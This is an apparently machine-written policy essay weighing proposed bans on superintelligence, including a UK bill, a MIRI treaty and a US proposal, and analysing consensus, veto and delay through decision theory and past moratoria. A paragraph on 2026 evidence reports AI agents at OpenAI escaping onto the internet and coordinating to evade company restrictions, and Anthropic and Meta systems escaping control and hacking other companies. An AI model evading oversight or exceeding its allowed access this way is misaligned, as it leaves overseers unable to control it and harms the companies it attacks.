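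Evidence of safety would not help a developer much. Someone who deliberately worked on superintelligence could not plead good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code. In a case of recklessness, the court would consider precautions against creating a superintelligence, but not those meant to manage the risks of one that already existed. The definition depends on what a system is capable of, which would weaken any argument that a system under reliable control cannot cause serious damage. So even if every computer scientist in the country agreed that a particular superintelligence was safe, building it would probably still be a crime until Parliament changed the law.

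The bill might also obstruct the research that could produce such agreement. It prohibits work aimed at letting AI systems carry out AI research with "material autonomy", and its definition of AI research includes devising ways to evaluate AI, so some automated safety research would presumably be illegal. Dean Ball complained that he couldn't see how research would proceed under the 2025 statement, and his complaint applies more strongly to the bill.

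The bill would allow changes over time only to the precautions required of developers of other AI systems. Before setting them, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a written assessment of the dangers, how each precaution would reduce them, and why the precautions were sufficient without being excessive. Ministers would have to review this assessment at least every six months. This procedure is more exacting than anything in the American summary, and it would force the government to publish its reasons. But ministers could use it only to loosen or tighten the precautions, not to end the ban.

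The government opposed the bill from the start. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Bills like Sobel's rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

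The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. The Commons sat that day, but UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists other private members' bills ahead of Sobel's. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate due six days later, led by another MP, as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. MPs therefore probably never reached Sobel's bill.

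### A treaty with conditions for ending it

The fullest plan for an institution to carry out the 2025 statement came from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council to set limits on AI development, and the council could later admit other powerful states.

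The main limit would be on computing power, measured by the arithmetic operations used to train a system. A developer planning a training run of 10²¹ operations would need no permission. At 5 × 10²³ operations, the developer would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor the run. Runs above 10²⁴ would be prohibited, which would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴. To make evasion harder, owners would have to use a monitored facility to house any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

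These limits would become ineffective if research continued. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹, five years from now, and its developer would no longer need permission to train it. They therefore also want to prohibit research that advances general AI, though they admit that prohibiting research is "normally a bad idea".

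They suggest several conditions for ending the halt. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also need an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence worked. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a single, globally monitored project would develop superintelligence cautiously. World leaders could add other requirements, such as dealing with mass unemployment.

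This is much more informative than the statement, because an outsider could check several of the conditions. The consensus would also be about whether known methods work, a narrower question than whether developers will act safely. But the governments would consider other things too, and they could end the agreement without a consensus. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their list does not include public approval.

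| Proposal | What stops | What would end the halt | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| MIRI researchers' treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Possibly a record of solved problems, consensus on methods, controls on misuse and a monitored project | A council led by the United States and China |
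| Sanders and Casar's pause | "Advanced" AI development | A working regulator with rules | The regulator, in effect |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | No condition | Congress, by repealing it |
| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence and specified steps towards it | No condition | Parliament, by repealing it |

Legislators may have left the conditions out because a criminal law has to make clear what conduct is legal, and a developer could not easily find out whether a consensus had formed. The drawback is that neither bill requires anyone to re-examine the evidence on superintelligence, whereas developers could at least learn from the 2025 statement what they would need to show.

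### What evidence would show that superintelligence was safe

The scientific condition is fairly clearly unmet. In a 2023 survey that the MIRI researchers cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that "the risk from present models is low". He also put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. If the people building the systems believe this, there is no consensus that development will be safe.

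Repeating such a survey could show whether experts were moving towards agreement, but somebody would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable and what proportion of experts must accept it before there is a consensus. If nine in ten researchers thought the danger negligible and the rest put it at 30 per cent, the minority's reasons would matter more than its size.

"Safely" and "controllably" also require different evidence. A company might be able to direct and shut down a system reliably and still use it to seize power. To show that a system is controllable, developers would need evidence that people can contain it, notice when it misbehaves and stop it. Showing that it is safe would also take evidence about the people in charge and about how easily others could steal or copy it. The MIRI list covers both, with alignment research for control and limits on misuse for safety.

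In 2026, the evidence on whether developers could control their AI was mostly discouraging. In July, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took almost two weeks to discover what had happened. By September, Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems.

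Better results would still call for caution. The MIRI researchers expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, failures in today's systems are strong evidence that the condition has not been met, while successes are much weaker evidence that it has. A long period without accidents might mean only that the systems were not yet capable of serious ones. It would be more convincing if researchers had a record of predicting how each new system would fail and preventing those failures.

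### Measuring public support

Polls show that the second condition has not been met either, at least in the United States. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among independents and 63 per cent among Republicans.

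The question combined the temporary pause and the permanent ban, so a voter who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. The result does not show how many voters were in that position, or how many would accept superintelligence if scientists came to agree that it was safe. A condition for lifting the ban depends on the second group. The Future of Life Institute has cited a different US poll, in which nearly 70 per cent of voters thought oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important. People can want oversight because they expect the companies to go ahead, so that figure is weaker evidence of support for a ban.

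A poll can therefore show the absence of buy-in more easily than its presence. Opposition of 68 per cent rules out strong support for building superintelligence. If opposition fell to 40 per cent, the other 60 per cent might include enthusiasts, people who had given up, and people with no opinion. A poll in one country also could not establish buy-in elsewhere.

A citizens' assembly, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed for AI, could deal with some of this. Members could say what evidence would change their minds, which a short telephone interview can hardly explore. The Cambridge review board of 1976 is an encouraging example, but it had to judge only one kind of experiment in one city. An assembly on superintelligence would face a much larger question, and most of the people affected by its advice would live in countries that had sent few members or none. Its verdict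 would probably be most useful as advice to elected governments, which could combine it with polls and a vote.

### Objections to a ban and Amodei's alternative

The British government's main objection to a ban is that regulators should deal with AI where people use it. Answering the Lords debate in January 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that existing regulators best understood the risks in their own fields. She argued that Britain would be safest if it remained competitive in AI, and pointed to the government's AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models. By September, however, the government was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

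Clement-Jones had already answered the point about use, arguing that once a system is more intelligent than its regulators, it is too late to control how people use it. This seems right if superintelligence would be as capable as its developers hope. Regulating AI in medicine or finance may work well for current systems, but it does not address whether a company should train a far more powerful one.

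Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared a one-sided moratorium more than Western development of superintelligence, because he thought superintelligence would take fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be easier to hide. North Korea got nuclear weapons, he said, even though they need huge facilities that outsiders can observe. But Hunt had asked about an international moratorium, and training the most powerful systems currently takes thousands of specialised chips, which al-Qaeda, Markham's other example, would struggle to assemble. His concern becomes more serious if algorithms keep improving, since each year developers would need fewer chips and could hide them more easily.

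The prospects for an international ban were poor. Baroness Neville-Jones, who thought a moratorium "highly desirable", doubted one was possible while Trump was president, and in September Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Out-Law expected the American bill to fail for similar reasons. Lord Patel thought a moratorium would delay advances in medicine and energy, an objection that would remain even if governments could agree on one. He wanted countries to cooperate on rules that allowed the useful work to continue.

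AI companies have at times offered to stop under certain conditions. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay their work if its dangers outgrew their safeguards, and says none had taken meaningful steps to honour them. Each company would have decided for itself whether its condition had been met. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. A company that expects at least one other to refuse can make that offer with little risk of having to pause.

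Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts objected that his plan would still allow dangerous progress, and Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". A practical advantage of a slowdown is that nobody has to decide when to lift it, because development never stops. It would give researchers more time to make superintelligence safe, but that time might not be enough.

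## Whether requiring consensus amounts to a veto

Unlike a slowdown, a ban that lasts until there is broad agreement needs a decision to end it, and its critics suspect that the agreement will never come. Charo's complaint that a global consensus on embryo editing was impossible applies at least as well to superintelligence. The argument behind the suspicion has four steps:

1. The ban stays until there is wide agreement that it should end.
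2. Some people will go on disagreeing, whatever the evidence.
3. Their disagreement is enough to prevent wide agreement.
4. So a minority can keep the ban in place, even if everyone else wants to end it.

A veto is the power to stop a decision by withholding agreement, so this argument gives the minority one. The second step is surely true of the public, because some people object to superintelligence on religious or political grounds that safety data cannot address. It is less certain for scientists, who have often come to agree on matters that once divided them. The third step is the most doubtful, because it depends on how many dissenters "broad" agreement allows.

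### How much depends on "broad"

Suppose that 15 groups, such as scientific academies, churches and trade unions, must decide whether to end the ban, and that each has a 0.9 probability of agreeing, independently of the others. The probability that all 15 agree is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. If the ban can end with up to three groups dissenting, the probability that it ends rises to about 0.94.

Real groups would not decide independently, because they would read the same studies and react to the same accidents, and some would follow others. In the extreme case, where all 15 always agree or refuse together, the probability is 0.9 under either rule.

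Some groups would also be harder to persuade than others. If one group never agrees, the probability of unanimity falls to zero, but the probability that at least 12 of the other 14 agree is still 0.84. The choice between the two rules therefore matters most when there are committed objectors, like the man who regards every embryo as a person.

The word "broad" in the superintelligence statement must allow for some dissent, so a lone objector has no veto, but a larger minority might. Four of the 15 groups could block a decision that needs 12, and the statement sets no threshold. Opponents and supporters of lifting the ban can therefore always dispute whether the remaining dissent is too wide, and whoever settles that dispute holds the real veto.

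### Unanimity and the status quo

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) explains why rules close to unanimity tend to produce deadlock. It compares two costs of any voting rule. External costs are the harm a person expects from decisions that others take against his interests. These costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, since anyone can block a decision that would harm him. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree. A rational person would choose the rule with the lowest total cost, which often requires far less than unanimity.

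The difficulty of reaching a decision rises most steeply as the required vote approaches unanimity. If a proposal needs six votes out of ten and one voter demands too much, the others can turn to someone else, but if it needs all ten, any voter can block it and hold out for the entire benefit. Buchanan and Tullock thought that the rewards would go to the most stubborn, and that large groups would hardly ever agree. *The Disunity of Unanimity* argues that voters may all support a proposal in principle and still fail to adopt it unanimously.

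A treaty on superintelligence could fail in the same way. A government might believe the technology had become safe but refuse to say so until the others offered it chips, money or a share of the profits. The ban would then continue even though nobody thought it necessary.

Buchanan and Tullock still favoured supermajorities, rules that require more than a simple majority of votes, as a protection for minorities. The British political theorist Brian Barry objected that such rules usually entrench the power of people with an interest in the status quo, according to Weale's memoir of him, *Brian Michael Barry* (2010). In the US Senate, for example, ending a debate takes a large majority, and southern senators used this rule for decades to obstruct civil rights bills.

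Rae (1975) argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that government by everyone's consent is logically impossible. He reasoned that doing nothing is also a policy, so when people disagree, any outcome overrides somebody. In his example, requiring consent lets a man keep his twenty-seventh fur coat for as long as he likes, rather than help feed a neighbour's sick child. Similarly, if lifting a ban on superintelligence required consensus, a healthy young person with time to wait might hold up a cure for someone who is dying.

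Barry's objection is weaker here than in ordinary politics, where the rich and powerful often benefit from the status quo. Some of the world's richest companies want to build superintelligence, and many objectors mainly want to stay alive. But workers who fear for their jobs and governments that are behind in AI also have an interest in the ban, and might use doubts about safety to prolong it.

### Testing for bias

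People often prefer an existing state of affairs merely because it exists. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some already had reliable service, and others had cheaper but much less reliable service. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the service they had, and only about 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

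Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for status quo bias, which they applied to the enhancement of human intelligence. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, has to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. If they cannot, they are probably biased.

A supporter of the ban could therefore consider whether the world would be better off with less capable AI than it has now. Some would say yes and easily pass the test, but those who would say no have to explain why AI development should stop roughly where it is.

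Supporters of a ban have a plausible answer to the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord accept that it can be prudent to leave things alone when the possible gains are low and the possible losses very high. They also concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. Superintelligence would be such a change. The test is harder to answer for anyone who wants to stop small improvements in AI, as a bill with a low threshold for "superintelligence" might.

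### When the possible loss outweighs the gain

Supporters of a consensus rule can admit that it favours the ban and argue that it should. Let B be the gain if superintelligence is safe, L the loss if it is not, and p the probability that it is safe. Proceeding has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(L + B). If the loss is 99 times the gain, p must exceed 0.99.

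Wide agreement is a rough way of setting such a high bar, because agreement among experts is not the same as a high probability of safety. A system that nearly all experts think is safe is probably safer than one that only 51 per cent of them would approve. But the experts might all agree that the probability of safety was 0.95, and they would then have a consensus against proceeding, because 0.95 is below the bar.

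Buchanan and Tullock also argued that when a collective decision could severely harm a person, he may rationally insist on near-unanimity, despite the difficulty of reaching it. Their example is a town that lets a landowner depart from its zoning rules only if nearly all the neighbours agree. The case for such a rule is presumably stronger when the decision could kill people.

The result depends on the values of L and B, and people disagree widely about them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. A catastrophe would therefore take away an average of 40 years of life, and success would add 1,360. The formula gives a minimum probability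 of safety of 40/1,400, or about 3 per cent, so launching would increase life expectancy even with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone.

That figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the required probability of safety would rise to two thirds. Most people would also value their next 40 years more than 40 years in the distant future, and Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His later calculations allow for this and recommend somewhat more caution.

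Leaving out future generations matters even more. Bostrom acknowledges that when they are counted, very long delays can be worthwhile if the delays make extinction less likely. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even higher risks. If so, a risk that is sensible for the people in charge of an AI company might be wrong for everyone else, which is a good reason to require agreement from outside the company.

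### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. If development is irreversible and better information will come later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Waiting can therefore be right even when going ahead at once is expected to bring a net benefit.

For example, let L be 99 and B be 1 again, and suppose the probability that the system is safe is 0.995. Launching now has an expected value of 0.995 − (0.005 × 99), or 0.5. Now suppose a ten-year wait would lose a tenth of the gain but reveal for certain whether the system was safe. If developers then launched only if it was safe, the expected value would be 0.995 × 0.9, or about 0.9. Waiting would be better unless it lost nearly half the gain.

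Real evidence would be less conclusive. In one of his models, Bostrom imagines a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of catastrophe. Suppose a judge thinks a system's risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent. After ten passes, the probability that the lower figure is correct is only 72 per cent, and the average risk is still about 3.5 per cent. That is too high if the probability of safety has to exceed 99 per cent. A judge could therefore reasonably refuse even after a long run of good results.

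Bostrom concludes that a policy of responding to evidence is better than a fixed delay, because developers can launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they go badly. He adds that this benefit depends on whether the people in charge are willing to respond. This matters for the veto argument because waiting has that benefit only if the people who can block a launch would change their minds on good evidence. Otherwise, everyone bears the delay without the benefit.

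### When one actor is enough

Without a common rule, whoever is most willing to proceed makes the decision. Suppose that superintelligence would be dangerous, that 20 companies or governments could build it, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to do so. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that someone can take a harmful step even if everyone involved wants what is best for the world, because the one who acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate of its value. Similarly, the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. Their example is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done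 the same, but it took only one for rabbits to become a national pest.

AI developers are not independent. They use similar methods and might all make the same mistake, which would make the true figure lower than 64 per cent. But they are also racing each other, and a developer who expects a rival to launch has less reason to hold back.

The curse is as much an argument against unanimity as it is for consensus. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same when any one member of a group can spoil a project. Suppose that superintelligence has become safe, that all 20 governments must approve it, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing. The probability that at least one blocks it is again 64 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the real example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

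They therefore recommend that groups decide together, and in their model a majority vote comes close to the best possible result. The errors in that model are symmetrical, so a majority is no more likely to approve a bad project than to reject an equally good one. When a mistaken launch could do 99 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, it makes sense to require more than a simple majority.

Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to carry out a project would leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among the leading AI companies would have this problem, since the companies exist largely because their founders wanted to build advanced AI.

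One reply is that the world owes much of its progress to people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favor such people, a concession that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes, but they answer that we may remember the successes better. The record was also bound to look encouraging about risks like superintelligence, because a fatal mistake would leave nobody to record it.

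### What delay costs

Bostrom's main reply to calls for a long pause is that about 170,000 people die every day. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock likewise count it as a loss when people fail to act together and miss a benefit. In her essay for The Hastings Center, Carolyn Neuhaus recalls hearing a similar complaint at the Hong Kong summit, that any delay to embryo editing meant more children born with serious diseases. She replied that democratic governance is slow but gives people equal power over the world they live in.

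About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day of its launch, a year's delay would save more of the people now living than would die because of it, provided the delay reduced the probability of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. That is a modest reduction while researchers are making progress on safety, but they would not achieve it if progress had stalled.

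This helps to explain a surprising pattern in Bostrom's results. Very fast progress in safety favours an early launch, because the risk soon becomes low, and very slow progress usually does too, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but steady, and even then it is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high.

Bostrom expects the most useful safety work to begin once a system is ready but not yet in general use, since researchers can then study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause then for some months or a few years. So even this case for speed includes a pause, but it would begin after the companies had built the dangerous system, much later than the 2025 statement demands.

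The harm from delay also depends on other progress in medicine. Bostrom considers a world where people expect ageing to slow by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, and suggests that a launch 50 years from now might then be sensible. A narrow ban that allowed medical AI could reduce the harm from delay in this way.

Arrow and Fisher's argument about irreversible choices also applies to waiting, because people who die during a delay cannot be brought back. But the survivors of a year's delay can still reconsider, which would be impossible after extinction. A delay would become comparable to extinction only if it never ended, and Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium might "calcify" into a permanent ban.

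The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, while healthy young people can wait for a safer one. So even people who agree completely about the facts have a reason to disagree about when to launch.

In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole calculation because Bostrom never asks whether people consent to the gamble. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population instead. He therefore accepts the veto argument against unanimity, although he strongly opposes rushing. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom told his critics that he would not endorse the paper's focus on existing people all things considered, but thought it worth investigating as one part of a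 more complex view.

### Whether the ban needs a consensus of its own

In *A case against a moratorium on germline gene editing*, Schaefer (2019) objected to the moratorium that Lander and colleagues had just proposed. He suggested that if ending a ban takes a consensus, starting one should too. Where no ban already existed, he thought it reasonable to demand broad societal consensus before imposing one, because a ban can deprive people of the benefits of research. He also thought that experts had no special authority to decide for everyone else how to weigh those benefits against the risks.

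Together, the two requirements can leave a country with no answer, because there may be no consensus either for banning superintelligence or for allowing it. One or the other will happen anyway, and Rae was right that somebody will not have consented to it. People therefore need a reason other than consensus to choose the default. The best one is probably that a mistaken launch may be impossible to correct, while a legislature can later lift a mistaken ban, though with some losses.

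This justifies letting an ordinary majority impose a ban, but not necessarily letting it bind later majorities. If 51 per cent of voters impose a ban that only 80 per cent can lift, a minority of 21 per cent could keep it for ever. An ordinary law would not have this effect in Britain, where Parliament can repeal its own statutes by a simple majority, even if they require consensus for repeal. The veto would be much stronger in a treaty or a constitution.

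### Objectors who raise the bar and developers who ignore it

Determined opponents might also raise their demands whenever researchers met the old ones, asking for ten years of good results after seeing five. Unless the test had been written down in advance, nobody could show that they had changed it. In the debate over embryo editing, however, the scientific academies changed the test by dropping the requirement for societal consensus within three years of the first summit. An unwritten standard is at least as easy to lower as to raise, particularly for people with money and official positions. In her essay for The Hastings Center, Chapman predicted that governments, investors, scientists and well-organised groups would probably control where the technology went.

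A written list of tests, like the one the American cloning panel produced in 2002, would restrain both sides, but it could be too rigid. Researchers may later discover a danger that nobody had foreseen, and an honest judge would then have to add a test.

A veto has no effect on people who ignore it, as He Jiankui showed. Suppose a ban reduced each of the 20 developers' chance of going ahead from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The probability that at least one did so would fall from 64 to 18 per cent, which is much better but still not safe. If cheaper training then increased the number of capable developers to 100, the probability would rise back to 63 per cent. Bostrom adds that a pause could drive the work underground or towards less scrupulous people and less cooperative states. These are good reasons to enforce a ban properly and not to let a deadlock drag on, because an initially harmless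 deadlock could become dangerous over twenty years.

### Remedies for deadlock

Several of the earlier moratoria, real or proposed, had some device for avoiding a permanent deadlock.

| Remedy | How it avoids deadlock | Who could still block a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The ban lapses unless legislators renew it | Enough legislators to renew the ban |
| Scheduled review | A committee must report by a set date | Whoever has to act on the report |
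| Supermajority | A stated share of votes is enough | Any minority above the remaining share |
| Named judge | One institution decides | That institution |
| National opt-out | Each country decides for itself | Nobody outside that country |

A ban with an expiry date would end unless it was renewed, but disagreement would still be a problem. If renewal required consensus, a minority who wanted superintelligence could end the ban by refusing to agree. Even if renewal took only an ordinary vote, the ban could lapse because a government was late to renew it, which is a weakness of Israel's cloning law. Because superintelligence would be so hard to reverse, it seems safer for the ban to stay in force when nobody acts.

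Scheduled reviews better suit a moratorium whose purpose is to allow time to learn. For example, a committee that must publish its findings every two years cannot stop people from objecting, but it can show whether their objections relate to the evidence. Such reviews are of little use unless someone is required to respond to them.

A supermajority rule specifies how much agreement counts as "broad". Rae would object that any rule short of unanimity overrides somebody, so in that respect agreement by all but one is no different from majority rule. This objection is serious if consensus is meant to secure everyone's consent, but matters much less if it is meant to avoid a mistake. A supermajority therefore suits the scientific condition of the 2025 statement better than the condition of public buy-in, which is at least partly about consent.

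Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, acknowledge that the easiest way to stop haggling is to let one person decide, and that the obvious danger is that this person's decision will harm everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues found that even an absurd rule that lets the tallest person able to act decide for the whole group would lift the unilateralist's curse. The rule would not protect the group from that person's errors. A panel with published criteria and members from outside the industry would be better, though both sides would then fight over its membership.

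National opt-outs are the least suitable way to avoid a veto over superintelligence. Lander and colleagues proposed them for embryo editing, to follow a five-year halt. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when each country follows its own law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it. An opt-out would also expose every other country to the risk, as it would with dangerous viruses.

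The other remedies work best together. Governments could keep the ban in force by default, have a named panel review the evidence against published tests every few years, and lift the ban only if the panel was satisfied and two thirds of the governments agreed. Just over a third of the governments could then keep the ban in place, and so could the panel. Both are vetoes, but no single government would hold one, and the panel would have to explain publicly which test the developers had failed.

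## How consensus was judged across the cases and how far superintelligence resembles them

The table answers the same five questions for each halt, real or proposed.

| Case | Condition | Judge | Evidence | Who was bound | How it ended or was breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Evaluate the hazards, or find ways to prevent spread | Scientists invited to Asilomar | Expert estimates and plans for weakened bacteria | Scientists everywhere, voluntarily | Show of hands, February 1975; no known breach |
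| Cambridge, 1976 | No adverse effect on public health in the city | Citizen board advised, council voted | Testimony from both sides | Laboratories in the city | Ordinance of February 1977; the riskiest work stayed banned |
| Cloning, Israel, 1999 | None; the ban lapses unless renewed | Knesset, advised by an ethics committee | Reports on science, ethics and law | Everyone in Israel | Renewed four times by 2020 |
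| Cloning, US panel, 2002 | A review finds it likely to be safe and effective, and a national dialogue favours reconsidering | A new scientific panel for safety; nobody for the dialogue | Animal experiments and public discussion | Nobody, as Congress passed no ban | No review; no confirmed birth |
| Mitochondrial donation, UK, 2008 | Techniques considered effective and safe | Expert panel advised, Parliament voted | Laboratory and animal experiments, plus consultation | Clinics in the UK | Parliament lifted the ban in 2015 |
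| Influenza (H5N1), 2012 | Explain benefits and safety measures, and allow time to review policies | The researchers, then each government | Meetings, publications and new policies | Signatories, voluntarily | Researchers ended it in January 2013 |
| Gain-of-function funding, US, 2014 | New rules for funding decisions | US government | The rules themselves | Recipients of federal money | Lifted in December 2017 |
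| Heritable editing, 2015 | Safety resolved, and broad societal consensus | Nobody named | Not specified | Scientists everywhere, voluntarily | He Jiankui breached it in 2018; later organisers dropped the societal condition |
| Heritable editing, 2019 call | A fixed term, then notice, evaluation and a national consensus | Each government | Consultation and international reports | Nobody, as no government made the pledge | Never began |
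| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Compelling evidence of no extraordinary danger | Nobody named | Not specified | Scientists, voluntarily; later, recipients of US federal money | Continues; no known breach |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Nobody named | Not specified | Nobody yet | No prohibition has begun |

### Who ended the halts, and on what grounds

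Five of these halts have ended. The Cambridge council, the British Parliament and the US government each used its legal authority to end one. The influenza researchers called off their own pause, and governments then decided when work could restart in their countries. Only the Asilomar halt ended through anything like a finding of consensus, and the organisers had chosen who attended. Nobody has yet lifted a halt on the ground that scientists in general, or society, had come to agree.

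That record is weaker evidence against the 2025 statement than it first appears, because none of the five halts was conditional on consensus. Among the biological cases, only the proposals on heritable editing required consensus, and nobody has seriously tried to show that it was reached, so such a condition remains largely untested.

The people who ended halts tended to accept less than the conditions required. At Asilomar they relied on weakened bacteria that did not yet exist. British MPs voted before researchers had finished some critical experiments, and the influenza researchers described their aims as only "close to being met" in some countries. Each decision was easier to defend because another safeguard remained, such as containment rules or a regulator's approval. The people judging whether the 2025 conditions for superintelligence had been met would have no such safeguard to justify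 leniency.

Those judging the cases reached verdicts on safety much more readily than on society's approval. Expert panels or meetings ruled on safety for recombinant DNA, cloning, mitochondrial donation and embryo editing, and some of their verdicts were negative. Nobody has formally found a societal condition met. The HFEA's report of "general support" for mitochondrial donation came closest, but the government's promise had not required it. The 2015 organisers found their own societal condition unmet, so a negative verdict seems easier to reach than a positive one. After the call for a ten-year halt to heritable editing, a reporter asked in Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* whether people would ever be ready for it, and "how would we even know?"

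Part of the reason is that experts can divide a safety question into smaller ones, as they did at Asilomar. Nobody has similar authority to report whether society approves, so critics can dismiss any report as the product of a badly worded poll. But a verdict that experts reach easily may still be wrong, and Berg later conceded that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks.

Whether vague conditions became looser or stricter when rewritten seems to depend on who rewrote them. Scientists who wanted a path to clinical trials dropped the requirement for societal consensus, which Chinese officials later put into their own guidelines, while scientists who feared mirror bacteria made their condition slightly stricter. The American cloning panel's detailed tests of 2002 remained as written, perhaps because nobody ever had to apply them.

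### Expensive chips and few developers

Anders Sandberg, who studied technology and its risks at Oxford, looked at attempts to ban products ranging from margarine to blinding lasers. He concludes in *Differential Technology Development* that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to develop it are strong, or when many parties are involved. Superintelligence has some features from each list.

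The high cost of training a leading model and the small number of actors able to do it both favour a halt at present. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. A handful of factories make nearly all such chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. He Jiankui, by contrast, needed only a small team and the equipment of a fertility clinic. Barnett, who works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of a halt, adds that few researchers can advance the most capable systems. A state that recruited them for a secret project might expose it by doing so.

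Ease of detection also favours a halt on large training runs. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, disputes this in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He points out that a data centre seen from a satellite might be mining bitcoin or streaming films, and compares suspicion of large data centres to assuming every speedboat off South America carries drugs. This is a good objection to relying on satellites, but a weaker one to having inspectors track chips from the factory and monitor their use. Barnett admits that the monitoring technology is still at the prototype stage and would have to withstand attack by a state. Even so, a training run is probably easier to find than an edited embryo in a fertility clinic.

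Research is much harder to detect. Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which would fail if they moved to a country that refused to cooperate. The US government faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tried and failed to limit the spread of strong encryption. Sandberg attributes the failure largely to how easily algorithms and code can be moved across borders.

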